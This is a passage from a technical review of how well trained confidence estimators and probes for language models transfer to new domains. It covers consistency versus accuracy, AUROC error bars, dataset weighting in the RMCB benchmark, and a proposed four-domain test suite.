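A positive Δr means that confidence correlates more strongly with accuracy than with consistency. Δr averaged −0.12 on the test categories of MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, and +0.27 on those of the arithmetic sets. On MedMCQA, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model's confidence never fell below 0.25, the accuracy of a blind guess, even though its accuracy was close to zero on many questions. On four-option arithmetic, its confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

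The researchers then tested every trained model on the test categories of all five datasets.

| Training data | Test data | Average Δr |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Models trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA tracked consistency even on arithmetic. Tracking accuracy therefore seems to depend on training with similar questions, not on some property of arithmetic.

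The order of learning supports this. In every dataset, confidence began to follow consistency early in training. With longer training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test categories. The models had apparently memorised how well they did on individual questions.

Yax and colleagues also looked for a gradual change with distance. For each test question, they took the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) to its 100 nearest training questions. They measured which signal the confidence was closer to with

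Δe = |accuracy − confidence| − |consistency − confidence|

For the reliably wrong answer in the first table, a confidence of 0.80 gives 0.79 − 0.08 = 0.71. The positive value means the confidence is closer to consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, each compared with five training sets, the correlation between distance and Δe was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in Δe (0.49² = 0.24).

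That link may come mostly from the arithmetic questions. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, Δr on arithmetic fell to 0.02 and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, Δr stayed at −0.13, so the probe does not simply copy consistency from the output layer, where consistency is easy to read. Computing the correlation with distance separately for each pair of training and test sets would show whether the link holds outside arithmetic.

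### Why the arithmetic test is interpolation

The arithmetic set has nine categories, one for each combination of three operations (addition, subtraction and multiplication) and three lengths of the smaller number (one, two or three digits). The test category, multiplication by a one-digit number, shares no questions with the other eight, but the training data include addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers and multiplication by longer numbers.

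An estimator trained on problems like 48,213 + 7 and 48,213 × 87 has learned how often the model succeeds at them. It can make a good guess about 48,213 × 7 by interpolating, because that problem is harder than the first and easier than the second. A good result does not show that the estimator would work on division, or even on multiplication if the training data had none. Leaving all three multiplication categories out of the training data would be a harder test.

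The philosophy questions in MMLU-Pro are further from the estimator's training data, which covers law and psychology. The model's accuracy on those subjects is weak evidence of whether it can answer a question on Kant.

### Can training teach a model to detect confident errors?

Yax and colleagues conclude that training may not teach models to detect their confident errors in general. Their argument has four steps:

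1. On questions unlike the training data, trained confidence follows consistency more closely than accuracy.
2. A confident error has high consistency and low accuracy.
3. On such questions, the estimator therefore gives confident errors a high confidence.
4. Training corrects this only for questions close to the training data.

The step from 1 to 3 is the weakest. Confidence could follow consistency more closely and still be somewhat lower for wrong answers. A direct test would compare right and wrong answers with the same consistency, which Yax and colleagues don't do.

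An estimator may also follow consistency only because it cannot detect confident errors, and not because following consistency is a separate skill. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 on each of 100 questions. That option is right on 80 of them, and on the other 20 the right option has a probability of 0.01. The model's average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78. An estimator that cannot identify the 20 errors minimises its squared error by giving all 100 questions a confidence of 0.78. It is well calibrated, but its confidence depends only on consistency. In a domain where the model's preferred option is right on half of such questions, average accuracy would be 0.49 and the same estimator would be overconfident by 0.29.

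The experiment also has a narrow scope. The models were small and compressed to four bits per weight. The estimators could not use written reasoning or the final answer, either of which might reveal a mistake. A different embedding model might give different distances.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B each MMLU question with the options in four orders. When the model gave the same wrong answer every time, all their estimators still had a high average confidence, between 0.65 and 0.89. A probe trained on correctness labels from MMLU averaged 0.67, so even training on the same dataset did not prevent high confidence in these wrong answers.

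Other evidence suggests the conclusion is too broad. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested how well several methods distinguish right answers from these errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ.

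| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset, plus a probe on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between sampled answers, so it was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, which Tan and colleagues selected for having no disagreement. The probe trained on the other dataset did much better than guessing, so it had learned something about confident errors that carried over.

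Two differences may explain why this probe did better than Yax and colleagues' results would suggest. It used activations from after the model had answered, and its training data for this test contained equal numbers of right answers and self-consistent errors, which made consistency a poor guide to correctness. Both datasets consist of factual questions, so the result does not show transfer to a distant subject. Still, an estimator trained on enough confident errors can detect some in a new dataset.

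A second model helps because models often make confident errors on different questions. Llama3.1-70B made a self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Self-consistent errors also matter more as models improve. On SciQ, larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples but about as many self-consistent ones.

### Estimators that need no correctness labels

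If a trained estimator falls back on consistency in a new domain, measuring consistency directly might work just as well. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) measures it by agreement between samples. Semantic entropy, which also accounts for the less common answers, groups samples by meaning and computes −Σ s ln s, where s is each group's share of the samples. Ten samples that split 6 to 4 between two answers have an entropy of 0.67. If the other four all differ from one another, the entropy rises to 1.23, although the most common answer still has a share of 0.6.

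In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict whether semantic entropy was high and another to predict correctness. The two sets detected wrong answers about equally well on familiar datasets, but on unfamiliar ones the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 0.022 to 0.105, depending on the model and answer length. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples did better than both but took about ten times as much compute.

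Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world. Another possible explanation is that probes trained on correctness learn which topics are hard in the training data. Both explanations fit Yax and colleagues' results, though all four datasets contained short factual questions and the models are now old. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) reports a similar advantage on new data for a Qwen2.5-32B probe trained without correctness labels.

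The advantage can disappear when confident errors are common. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on correctness separated right from wrong answers, but probes trained on semantic entropy did not. According to the paper, entropy predicts correctness especially poorly on TruthfulQA because models often confidently state the misconceptions it tests.

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It uses an untrained score that measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the text. If an attention head gives token i a weight of wᵢ, the spread is 1 − Σ wᵢ². This is 0 when one token has all the weight and 0.75 when four tokens share it equally. The researchers average the spread over all heads and treat a higher average as a sign of a wrong answer.

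This score had an average AUROC of 0.736 over five models and five datasets. A probe trained with correctness labels on the individual heads' spreads reached 0.867 on its own dataset, but on other datasets it beat the untrained average by only 0.001. An ordinary probe on the model's activations scored 0.868 on its own dataset and 0.739 on others. The paper also reports a loss of 0.299 for such probes, which doesn't match the 0.129 difference between those two scores.

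Length could account for some of the untrained score's success. Ostmeier and colleagues limited outputs to 768 tokens and removed unfinished answers from the training data but not from the tests. A longer output gives each head more tokens to spread its attention over, so a high spread may partly indicate an unfinished answer, which is usually wrong. The score did best on MATH (0.88) and MedMCQA (0.81), where reasoning models tend to write long outputs. Repeating the test on only finished answers would show how much length matters.

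Xi and colleagues got better transfer by training on correctness labels. Their probe, trained on TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B, had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.913 on EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812. The result is strong, but stated confidence is an easier baseline to beat than agreement between samples.

They also tested consistency as a training target. They fine-tuned models to state a confidence equal to one of three labels and measured the average ECE on three new factual datasets.

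| Label for stated confidence | ECE, Qwen3-14B | ECE, Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's sampled answers that are right | 0.227 | 0.251 |
| Share of sampled answers that agree | 0.236 | 0.169 |
| Score from the correctness probe | 0.113 | 0.140 |

Labels based on agreement worked about as well as accuracy labels for Qwen and better for Ministral, though they required no marking of answers. The probe's scores worked best for both models. Xi and colleagues think this is because the probe's scores contain only what the model's activations encode, which the model can learn to report. Accuracy labels also contain variation that the model can only memorise question by question.

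Consistency measures and correctness probes can also complement each other. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found rank correlations of only 0.34 to 0.54 between semantic entropy and a correctness probe on TriviaQA, and combining the two usually improved results. But they trained and tested the probe on the same benchmarks, so it might contribute much less on a new domain.

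### Is the link between confidence and correctness stable?

To turn a consistency score into a probability, a developer has to know how often answers with that score are right. If that rate were the same for every task, the developer could measure it once on any dataset.

In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) propose this for individual tokens. They gave models reference answers one token at a time and recorded, at each confidence level, how often the next token matched the model's first choice, second choice and so on. They then used these rates to stop models from sampling tokens that were likely to be wrong.

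The researchers set the cutoffs for GSM8K in two ways, from GSM8K's training data and from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. With a majority vote over 32 samples, Qwen2.5-0.5B got 47.4% of GSM8K right with the GSM8K cutoffs, 46.5% with the Alpaca cutoffs, and 38.6% without cutoffs. The researchers suggest that the link between confidence and correctness is relatively stable, but call this a hypothesis.

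The evidence that the link between confidence and correctness holds across domains is thin. The experiment measures final accuracy, which can stay the same even if the link changes. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B scored 93% to 94% with either set of cutoffs or with none, so their results could not have revealed a difference. Li, Su and colleagues also point to similar confidence curves for models of different sizes, but these curves all come from Alpaca. The fitted relationship had a larger error on MBPP than on GSM8K (0.237 against 0.134). The labels also depend on exact wording, since a token counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer.

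For whole answers, Xi and colleagues' results contradict the hypothesis. They used isotonic regression to map Qwen3-14B's stated confidence to its accuracy on TriviaQA. The recalibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.013 on new TriviaQA questions but 0.274 on the three other factual datasets.

The probabilities of the answer tokens were even less stable. If they were too high throughout, the reported accuracy and ECE imply that they averaged about 0.98 on TriviaQA and 0.95 on the other datasets, while the model answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 26% of the others. This method may work less well on reasoning models because they have usually reached an answer before they write those tokens.

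The probe's probabilities stayed much better calibrated on the factual datasets, with an ECE of at most 0.08 for Qwen3-14B. On MATH-500, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated, so a developer would have to refit them for mathematics.

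## Unequal categories, averages and error bars

A transfer study usually combines an estimator's results on several datasets into one score, which depends on how much weight each dataset gets. This weighting matters for RMCB because its test sets differ greatly in size. LegalBench supplies 40.7% of the 51,951 test questions, while FinQA supplies 2.2%. One LegalBench task, on countries' citizenship rules, has 9,306 questions, or 44% of LegalBench and 18% of the whole test set.

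If every question counts equally, the large datasets dominate. The effective number of datasets measures how much:

effective number = 1 / Σ (share of each dataset)²

Six datasets of equal size give 6, and a test set with nearly all its questions in one dataset gives a number close to 1. For RMCB the result is

1 / (0.407² + 0.231² + 0.125² + 0.118² + 0.096² + 0.022²) = 1 / 0.259 = 3.9

A score that counts every question equally therefore draws on about as much variety as four datasets of equal size. The same calculation for the 15 tasks in LegalBench also gives 3.9.

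### Three ways to average

A pooled score gives every question equal weight. An average over datasets gives every dataset equal weight, and an average over categories, such as legal tasks or school subjects, gives every category equal weight. Many papers call a pooled score a micro average and the other two macro averages.

The invented Brier scores below show how the choice can reverse the order of two estimators. The Brier score is a mean over answers, so the pooled score is simply an average weighted by the number of questions. (AUROC does not work this way, because a pooled AUROC also compares answers from different datasets.)

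| Dataset and category | Questions | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law: citizenship | 800 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Law: housing | 100 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Law: contracts | 100 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Finance | 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| **Pooled** | | **0.190** | 0.207 |
| **Average over two datasets** | | 0.217 | **0.204** |
| **Average over four categories** | | **0.208** | 0.220 |

Lower is better, so A wins on law and B wins on finance. Law has 1,000 of the 1,100 questions, so A is ahead in the pooled score. Averaging over datasets gives finance half the weight and puts B ahead. Averaging over categories puts A ahead again, but only because law is split into three categories and finance is kept as one.

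RMCB's results for Phi-4-mini show the same reversal between TLCC-LSTM, which uses token probabilities, and SFHS-LSTM, which uses activations. SFHS-LSTM has the better average Brier score when the six datasets count equally (0.215 against 0.229), but TLCC-LSTM has the better score when every answer counts equally (0.225 against 0.231). Most of the difference comes from FinQA, where TLCC-LSTM scores 0.355 and SFHS-LSTM scores 0.244. FinQA has a sixth of the weight in the first average and 2% in the second. Both rankings stay the same if MedMCQA, whose answer key is doubtful, is left out.

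Averaging over categories instead of tasks does not always change the ranking much. *GENEB* (2026) ranked 40 genomic models by their average over 100 tasks and by their average over 13 task categories, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Rankings are more likely to change when the scores are close, as they are for the best estimators in RMCB.

Some benchmarks combine ranks or standardised scores instead. *ScoringBench* (2026) ranks the models within each dataset and averages the ranks. It also separately averages standardised scores, which measure how many standard deviations each score is from the dataset's mean. Both methods stop a dataset with unusually large differences from deciding the result. However, averaging ranks gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.1, and standardising can inflate small differences on a dataset where all the estimators perform about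 equally. Both methods' results also depend on which other estimators are compared.

### What equal weights repair

Khanmohammadi and colleagues weight the six datasets equally, so FinQA counts as much as LegalBench, which is 19 times as large. Equal weighting is sensible for a study of transfer, since a dataset's size mostly reflects how easy its questions were to collect.

Weighting datasets equally does not change the weights within a dataset, though. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to balance the legal selection by sorting LegalBench's tasks into six types of legal reasoning and sampling up to five tasks from each. But they kept every question from the sampled tasks, so the smallest task has 50 questions while the citizenship task has about 44% of the weight in the legal Brier score. As with the familiar subjects in MMLU-Pro, an estimator that does well on that task can appear to have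 some skill in law even if it fails on the other 14.

Another problem with the AUROC for LegalBench is that it compares answers from different tasks, so an estimator could raise its score by recognising the task. If the answering model were equally accurate on every task, 74% of the pairs of right and wrong answers would come from different tasks.

Pooling tasks can also hide calibration errors. Suppose an estimator gives a confidence of 0.7 to 200 answers, half from a task on which 90% are right and half from a task on which 50% are right. The pooled ECE is zero because 70% of all the answers are right, but the ECE on each task is 0.20.

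A simple average over every category would create a new imbalance. BIG-Bench Hard has 27 tasks, MedMCQA 20 subject labels, LegalBench 15 tasks, MMLU-Pro 14 categories and MATH seven subjects. If FinQA counts as one category, there are 84 in total, and BIG-Bench Hard gets 32% of the weight with 13% of the questions. Averaging in two steps is better, first over the categories within each dataset and then over the datasets. The citizenship task would then have a fifteenth of the weight in the legal score. However, tiny tasks would have as much influence as large ones in the same dataset, even though their scores are much less precise.

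### Few wrong answers

The precision of an AUROC depends on how many answers are right and how many are wrong, not just on the total. RMCB has 4,384 answers from Qwen3-8B on MATH, but only 262 are wrong. Every pair compared in the AUROC includes a wrong answer, so the small number of wrong answers limits its precision.

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error in 1982. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, gives it in a convenient form. For an AUROC of A,

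SE² = A(1 − A)² / [(2 − A) × number wrong] + A²(1 − A) / [(1 + A) × number right]

For an AUROC of 0.65 on Qwen3-8B's MATH answers, this is

SE² = 0.0590 / 262 + 0.0896 / 4,122 = 0.000225 + 0.000022 = 0.000247

so the standard error is 0.016, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.68. The wrong answers account for 91% of the variance. Doubling the number of right answers would lower the standard error only from 0.0157 to 0.0154. About 600 right and 600 wrong answers would be as informative as all 4,384.

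The next table gives the standard error of an AUROC of 0.65 on other sets of answers in RMCB.

| Answering model and dataset | Right | Wrong | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LegalBench | 13,997 | 6,723 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 7,624 | 2,338 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 4,122 | 262 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 382 | 656 | 0.018 |
| Magistral, MATH | 193 | 4,396 | 0.022 |
| Magistral, FinQA | 32 | 990 | 0.053 |

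For Qwen3-8B, MATH is hardly more informative than FinQA, although it has four times as many answers. Magistral got only 32 FinQA questions right, so a true AUROC of 0.65 could easily be measured as 0.55 or 0.75.

The formula needs only the AUROC and the two counts, so readers can apply it to published results. It assumes a typical shape for the distribution of scores, but Nicholls found that it agreed closely with a method that uses the individual scores across 40 sets of molecules. The two largest disagreements were on sets with only 8 and 16 positive cases.

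The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the formula can understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. A finance test would have the same problem if it included several questions about one company's report.

Comparing two estimators requires the standard error of the difference between their AUROCs. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance when both use the same cases:

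Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 × Cov(A₁, A₂)

If two estimators each have a standard error of 0.016 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.010. Without correlation, it would be 0.023. Two estimators scored on the same answers can therefore differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap.

### Precision-recall scores

Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUCPR, because wrong answers are often rare. If right answers are the positive class, as in RMCB, precision is the share of right answers among those above a confidence threshold, and recall is the share of all right answers that are above it. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold.

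Unlike AUROC, AUCPR depends on the base rate. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) points out that a classifier that guesses has an average precision, a common way of computing AUCPR, equal to the share of positive cases. ETTIN-HGA ranks Phi-4-mini's answers better on MMLU-Pro than on MATH, with an AUROC of 0.771 versus 0.694. Its AUCPR is lower on MMLU-Pro, at 0.814 versus 0.967, because guessing would score only 0.54 there, compared with 0.92 on MATH.

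The score also depends on which class is treated as positive. If wrong answers were the positive class, guessing would score 0.08 on MATH instead of 0.92. This choice is more useful for finding errors, because precision then measures the share of flagged answers that are wrong. *Metrics reloaded* gives a simulated example with few positive cases in which the AUROC is 0.95 but the average precision is 0.32, so most flagged cases could still be false alarms.

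AUCPR is not always the better measure when classes are unequal. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common claim that it is. Precision-recall curves are also imprecise when samples are small and classes very unequal, according to *Resolving power* (2023). AUROC is the safer measure of ranking for transfer between datasets with different base rates. AUCPR can still compare estimators on one dataset if it is reported with the base rate.

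Ties can distort even that comparison. On Phi-4-mini's MedMCQA answers, one of RMCB's graph-based estimators, GNN-CD-ft-GCN2Conv-dual, has an AUCPR of 0.471, about twice the base rate of 0.23, but an AUROC of only 0.516. Its Brier score of 0.620 suggests that it gave most answers a confidence near 1. A common program starts the precision-recall curve at a precision of 1 and draws a straight line to the next point. If every answer has the same confidence, the area under that curve is (1 + base rate) / 2, or about 0.62 here, even though the estimator cannot rank the answers. Ties would explain the high AUCPR, though only the individual scores could confirm this.

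### A sample of datasets

RMCB's 51,951 questions give precise scores on its six test sets. They are much weaker evidence of how an estimator would do on a seventh dataset, because questions from one dataset share a source, a format and often a subject. The sample size is the number of datasets for a claim about new datasets, and the number of domains for a claim about new domains. A test of transfer from mathematics to law that uses one legal dataset has a sample size of one, however many questions the dataset has.

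The statistics are the same as for questions that share a passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such questions. If sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ the mean over n questions and c a cluster of related questions, then

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (sᵢ − s̄) )² ]

Suppose a test has ten passages with ten questions each, and a model gets every question right on five passages and every question wrong on the other five. The mean is 0.5. The ordinary standard error, which treats the 100 answers as independent, is 0.05. In the clustered formula, the deviations within each passage add up to 5 or −5, so the standard error is √250 / 100 = 0.16, the same as for ten independent questions.

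On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The clustered standard error formula applies to scores that are means over answers, such as the Brier score. For AUROC, researchers usually resample whole clusters instead.

How much clustering matters depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between clusters. With m questions in each cluster, the variance of the mean rises by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

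design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Accuracy on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. With ρ = 0.74, the formula predicts an increase by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8. The actual factor was about 3.5, mainly because each draw of 100 templates used much of the available pool, so accuracy varied unusually little between those draws.

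Even a small ρ matters when the clusters are as large as RMCB's datasets. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found a median ρ of 0.034. If datasets of questions had the same ρ, six equal datasets of any size would be worth at most 6 / 0.034 = 176 independent questions for predicting the score on new datasets. With RMCB's unequal sizes and every question counted equally, the limit would be 3.87 / 0.034 = 114. ρ for datasets could be quite different, but the calculation shows why adding questions to LegalBench would not help.

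### How wide the intervals are with six datasets

ETTIN-HGA's AUROCs on Phi-4-mini's answers range from 0.497 to 0.771, with a mean of 0.641 and a standard deviation of 0.117. The standard error of the mean over datasets is 0.117 / √6 = 0.048. With so few datasets, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. Student's t distribution gives 2.57 for six values, so the interval is

0.641 ± 2.57 × 0.048 = 0.52 to 0.76

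Applying the Hanley-McNeil formula to each dataset gives a standard error of only 0.005 for the same mean and an interval of 0.63 to 0.65. This narrow interval applies to new questions from the same six datasets, whereas the wide one applies to new datasets of a similar kind. If the scores kept the same spread, narrowing the wide interval to ±0.05 would take about 24 datasets.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues report neither interval. The figures after the ± signs in their main results, such as 0.670 ± 0.03 for ETTIN-HGA, are standard deviations over the six answering models, so they measure how much the result varies from model to model. Adding models would not make the result more certain for a new dataset, because every model answered questions from the same datasets.

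Comparing two estimators is easier, because a dataset that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. On Phi-4-mini's answers, ETTIN-HGA's AUROC is on average 0.071 higher than stated confidence's. The interval for new datasets, from the six differences, is 0.01 to 0.13, so the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain. ETTIN-HGA's lead over ETTIN is 0.006, with an interval of −0.010 to 0.022, which is no evidence of a difference in ranking.

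Researchers can also estimate these intervals by resampling. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this for SWE-bench. Stratified resampling draws new tasks within each repository and keeps the mix of repositories roughly fixed. Cluster resampling draws whole repositories, so it includes the effects that tasks from the same repository share. To apply cluster resampling to RMCB, an analyst would draw six datasets at random from the six, allowing repeats, compute the average, and do this thousands of times.

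Six datasets are too few for cluster resampling to work well. For ETTIN-HGA, the resampled averages have a standard deviation of 0.043, which implies an interval of about ±0.085, narrower than the ±0.122 from the t distribution. Qiu found that 95% intervals from cluster resampling contained the true score 91% of the time with tasks from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. With a single dataset, every resample is identical, so resampling cannot measure how much datasets differ.

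Qiu proposes estimating the variation between sources from earlier results. On SWE-bench, the results of ten earlier systems predicted well how much precision a typical new system would lose when its tasks came from only a few repositories. Researchers could do the same for confidence estimators if studies published scores by dataset. Another option is a hierarchical model, which estimates the variation between questions and between datasets together. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes HiBayES, a hierarchical model that shares information between groups. But six datasets contain little information about the variation between datasets, so the result would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

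All these methods treat the datasets as a random sample, which they rarely are. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 27% of the benchmarks it reviewed used convenience samples, such as questions from an existing exam. RMCB's six test sets are well-known benchmarks with answers that are easy to mark. The interval of 0.52 to 0.76 is therefore weak evidence of how estimators perform on questions that few benchmarks contain, such as whether a contract clause is wise.

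### Weighting by expected use

Someone who plans to use an estimator may care more about its score on their own mix of questions than about an equal average. If w_d is the share of questions they expect from domain d, the score is

expected score = Σ w_d × score_d

Suppose a bank expects 70% of its questions to be about finance, 20% about law and 10% about general subjects, and uses FinQA, LegalBench and MMLU-Pro to represent them. For Phi-4-mini's answers, the expected Brier score is 0.320 for TLCC-LSTM and 0.246 for SFHS-LSTM, so the bank should prefer SFHS-LSTM. For a legal charity that asks only about law, the scores would be 0.256 for TLCC-LSTM and 0.271 for SFHS-LSTM. The charity should use neither, because always giving a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

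Weighting test sets equally is not neutral either. RMCB's average gives general reasoning a third of the weight because Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose two general test sets out of six. Adding another general set would have raised that share to three sevenths. *Measuring what Matters* recommends sampling questions so that they represent the whole task, which supports weighting categories by how much each is used in practice, when that is known.

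However, the weights are often hard to know. A company may not have records of its questions, and the mix can change after people start using the system. A public benchmark has many users with different needs. Researchers who set the weights after seeing the results can pick ones that favour their own method. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) accepts weighted averages as long as the weights are reported, but fixing the weights in advance is a better safeguard.

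Weighting by use also reduces the effective amount of evidence. The bank's weights give an effective number of 1 / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1.9 datasets, and its decision depends mainly on the 979 FinQA answers. The bank would learn more from a second finance dataset than from the other 43,430 Phi-4-mini answers in RMCB.

For a study of transfer, weighting datasets equally, and tasks equally within each dataset, seems the best default. If the study also publishes scores for every dataset and task, users can apply their own weights to the Brier score, but not to a pooled AUROC. A bank that wants one ranked list of finance and law answers to check needs the individual confidence scores and correctness labels.

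## Building a suite and matching each comparison to a claim

Benchmark papers usually report one score for each estimator on each new dataset. Whether that score supports a claim about transfer depends on what the researchers compare it with.

### The argument from a same-domain test

The usual argument from a same-domain test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The estimator did not train on the test dataset.
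2. The training data covered the test dataset's subject.
3. The estimator scores well on the test dataset.
4. The estimator therefore generalises within that subject.

Different dataset names are not enough to establish the first premise, which requires a search for repeated and reworded questions. The second premise often rests on a broad label, such as RMCB's "law", which covers both Swiss exam essays and yes/no questions about housing posts. The third premise needs a standard for "well", such as the score of an untrained estimator.

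Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the score is also close to an in-distribution score, preferably one measured on the same test questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not report an in-distribution score for RMCB, so their results can't support the conclusion.

The words "within that subject" require a further comparison, with an estimator trained on no questions from the subject. Suppose an estimator trained partly on medical questions has an AUROC of 0.75 on a new medical dataset. If one trained on no medical questions also reaches 0.75, the medical training did not improve AUROC, and the result provides little evidence about medicine as a domain.

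In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons, though they grouped datasets by task instead of subject. They trained over 2,000 probes, making the training data less similar to the test data while keeping the amount constant. Their score measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the least confident ones are removed, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table gives averages over three short-answer question sets for a probe on middle-layer activations.

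| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None: the probability the model gave its answer | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Probes trained on another question-answering dataset did no better than probes trained on summaries, so sharing a task with the test set did not help. Both did much worse than the untrained score. However, the untrained score was no better than guessing on datasets with long answers, so it is not always a strong baseline.

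Few papers include all these comparisons. Of the earlier papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 54% tested only one type of shift and 46% left out strong untrained baselines. No two used the same combination of new datasets.

### When several things change at once

Out-of-domain claims are hard to test by switching datasets, because datasets differ in more than subject. Moving from GSM8K to LegalBench, for example, changes the subject from mathematics to law, but it also changes the answer format from a number to a yes or no and lowers Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 97% to 68%. Any of these changes could cause an estimator trained on mathematics to score badly on law, so a low score doesn't support the typical conclusion that the estimator fails to transfer to a new subject. A high score is also ambiguous, because the new dataset may be easy to judge.

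The best remedy is to change one thing at a time. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) does this for programming. It uses the same problems in Python, C++ and Java, and assigns each problem to the same set, training or test, in all three languages. An estimator trained on Python and tested on Java is therefore tested on new problems of the same kind in a new language. The paper also tests transfer between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries, but that comparison changes much more than one thing.

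The language and benchmark tests gave different results. One probe uses only the part of the activations that controls the model's verdict on a program. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, it predicted whether the verdict was right better than the model's output probability did, with an AUROC 0.11 higher in distribution and 0.09 higher in a new language. This advantage did not carry over consistently to the other benchmark or to a second model. The language test alone could have led to an unqualified claim that the probe was robust.

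Researchers can isolate the effect of answer format by asking each multiple-choice question twice, once with its options and once without, leaving out questions that make no sense without them. They cannot isolate the subject in the same way, because a medical question cannot be turned into an equivalent legal one. If removing the options lowers the estimator's score as much as changing the subject does, the subject is probably not the main reason the estimator transfers poorly.

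### A plan for four domains

Suppose a team wants to test a linear probe on one answering model in mathematics, medicine, law and finance. It picks two datasets for each domain, one multiple-choice and one open-answer. The eight datasets should come from different sources. If all the multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, a probe tested on its law questions would have trained on other questions written and selected in the same way.

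The team splits each dataset once into training and test questions. It then trains 12 probes, each on 7,000 labelled answers:

| Probes | Training answers | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, one for each dataset | 1,000 from that dataset and 6,000 from the other three domains | In-distribution on that dataset, same-domain on the other dataset in its domain |
| Four, one for each domain left out | 7,000 from the other three domains | Out-of-domain on both datasets in the missing domain |

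For example, the probe trained on the medical multiple-choice set provides the in-distribution score for that set and the same-domain score for the medical open-answer set. The probe trained without medical data provides the out-of-domain score for both. Each dataset therefore has three scores, or arms, on the same test questions, and the suite has 24 scores in total.

Every probe trains on both answer formats, so a new subject never comes with a new format. The team can keep the formats in equal proportions by adjusting how many answers it takes from each of the other datasets.

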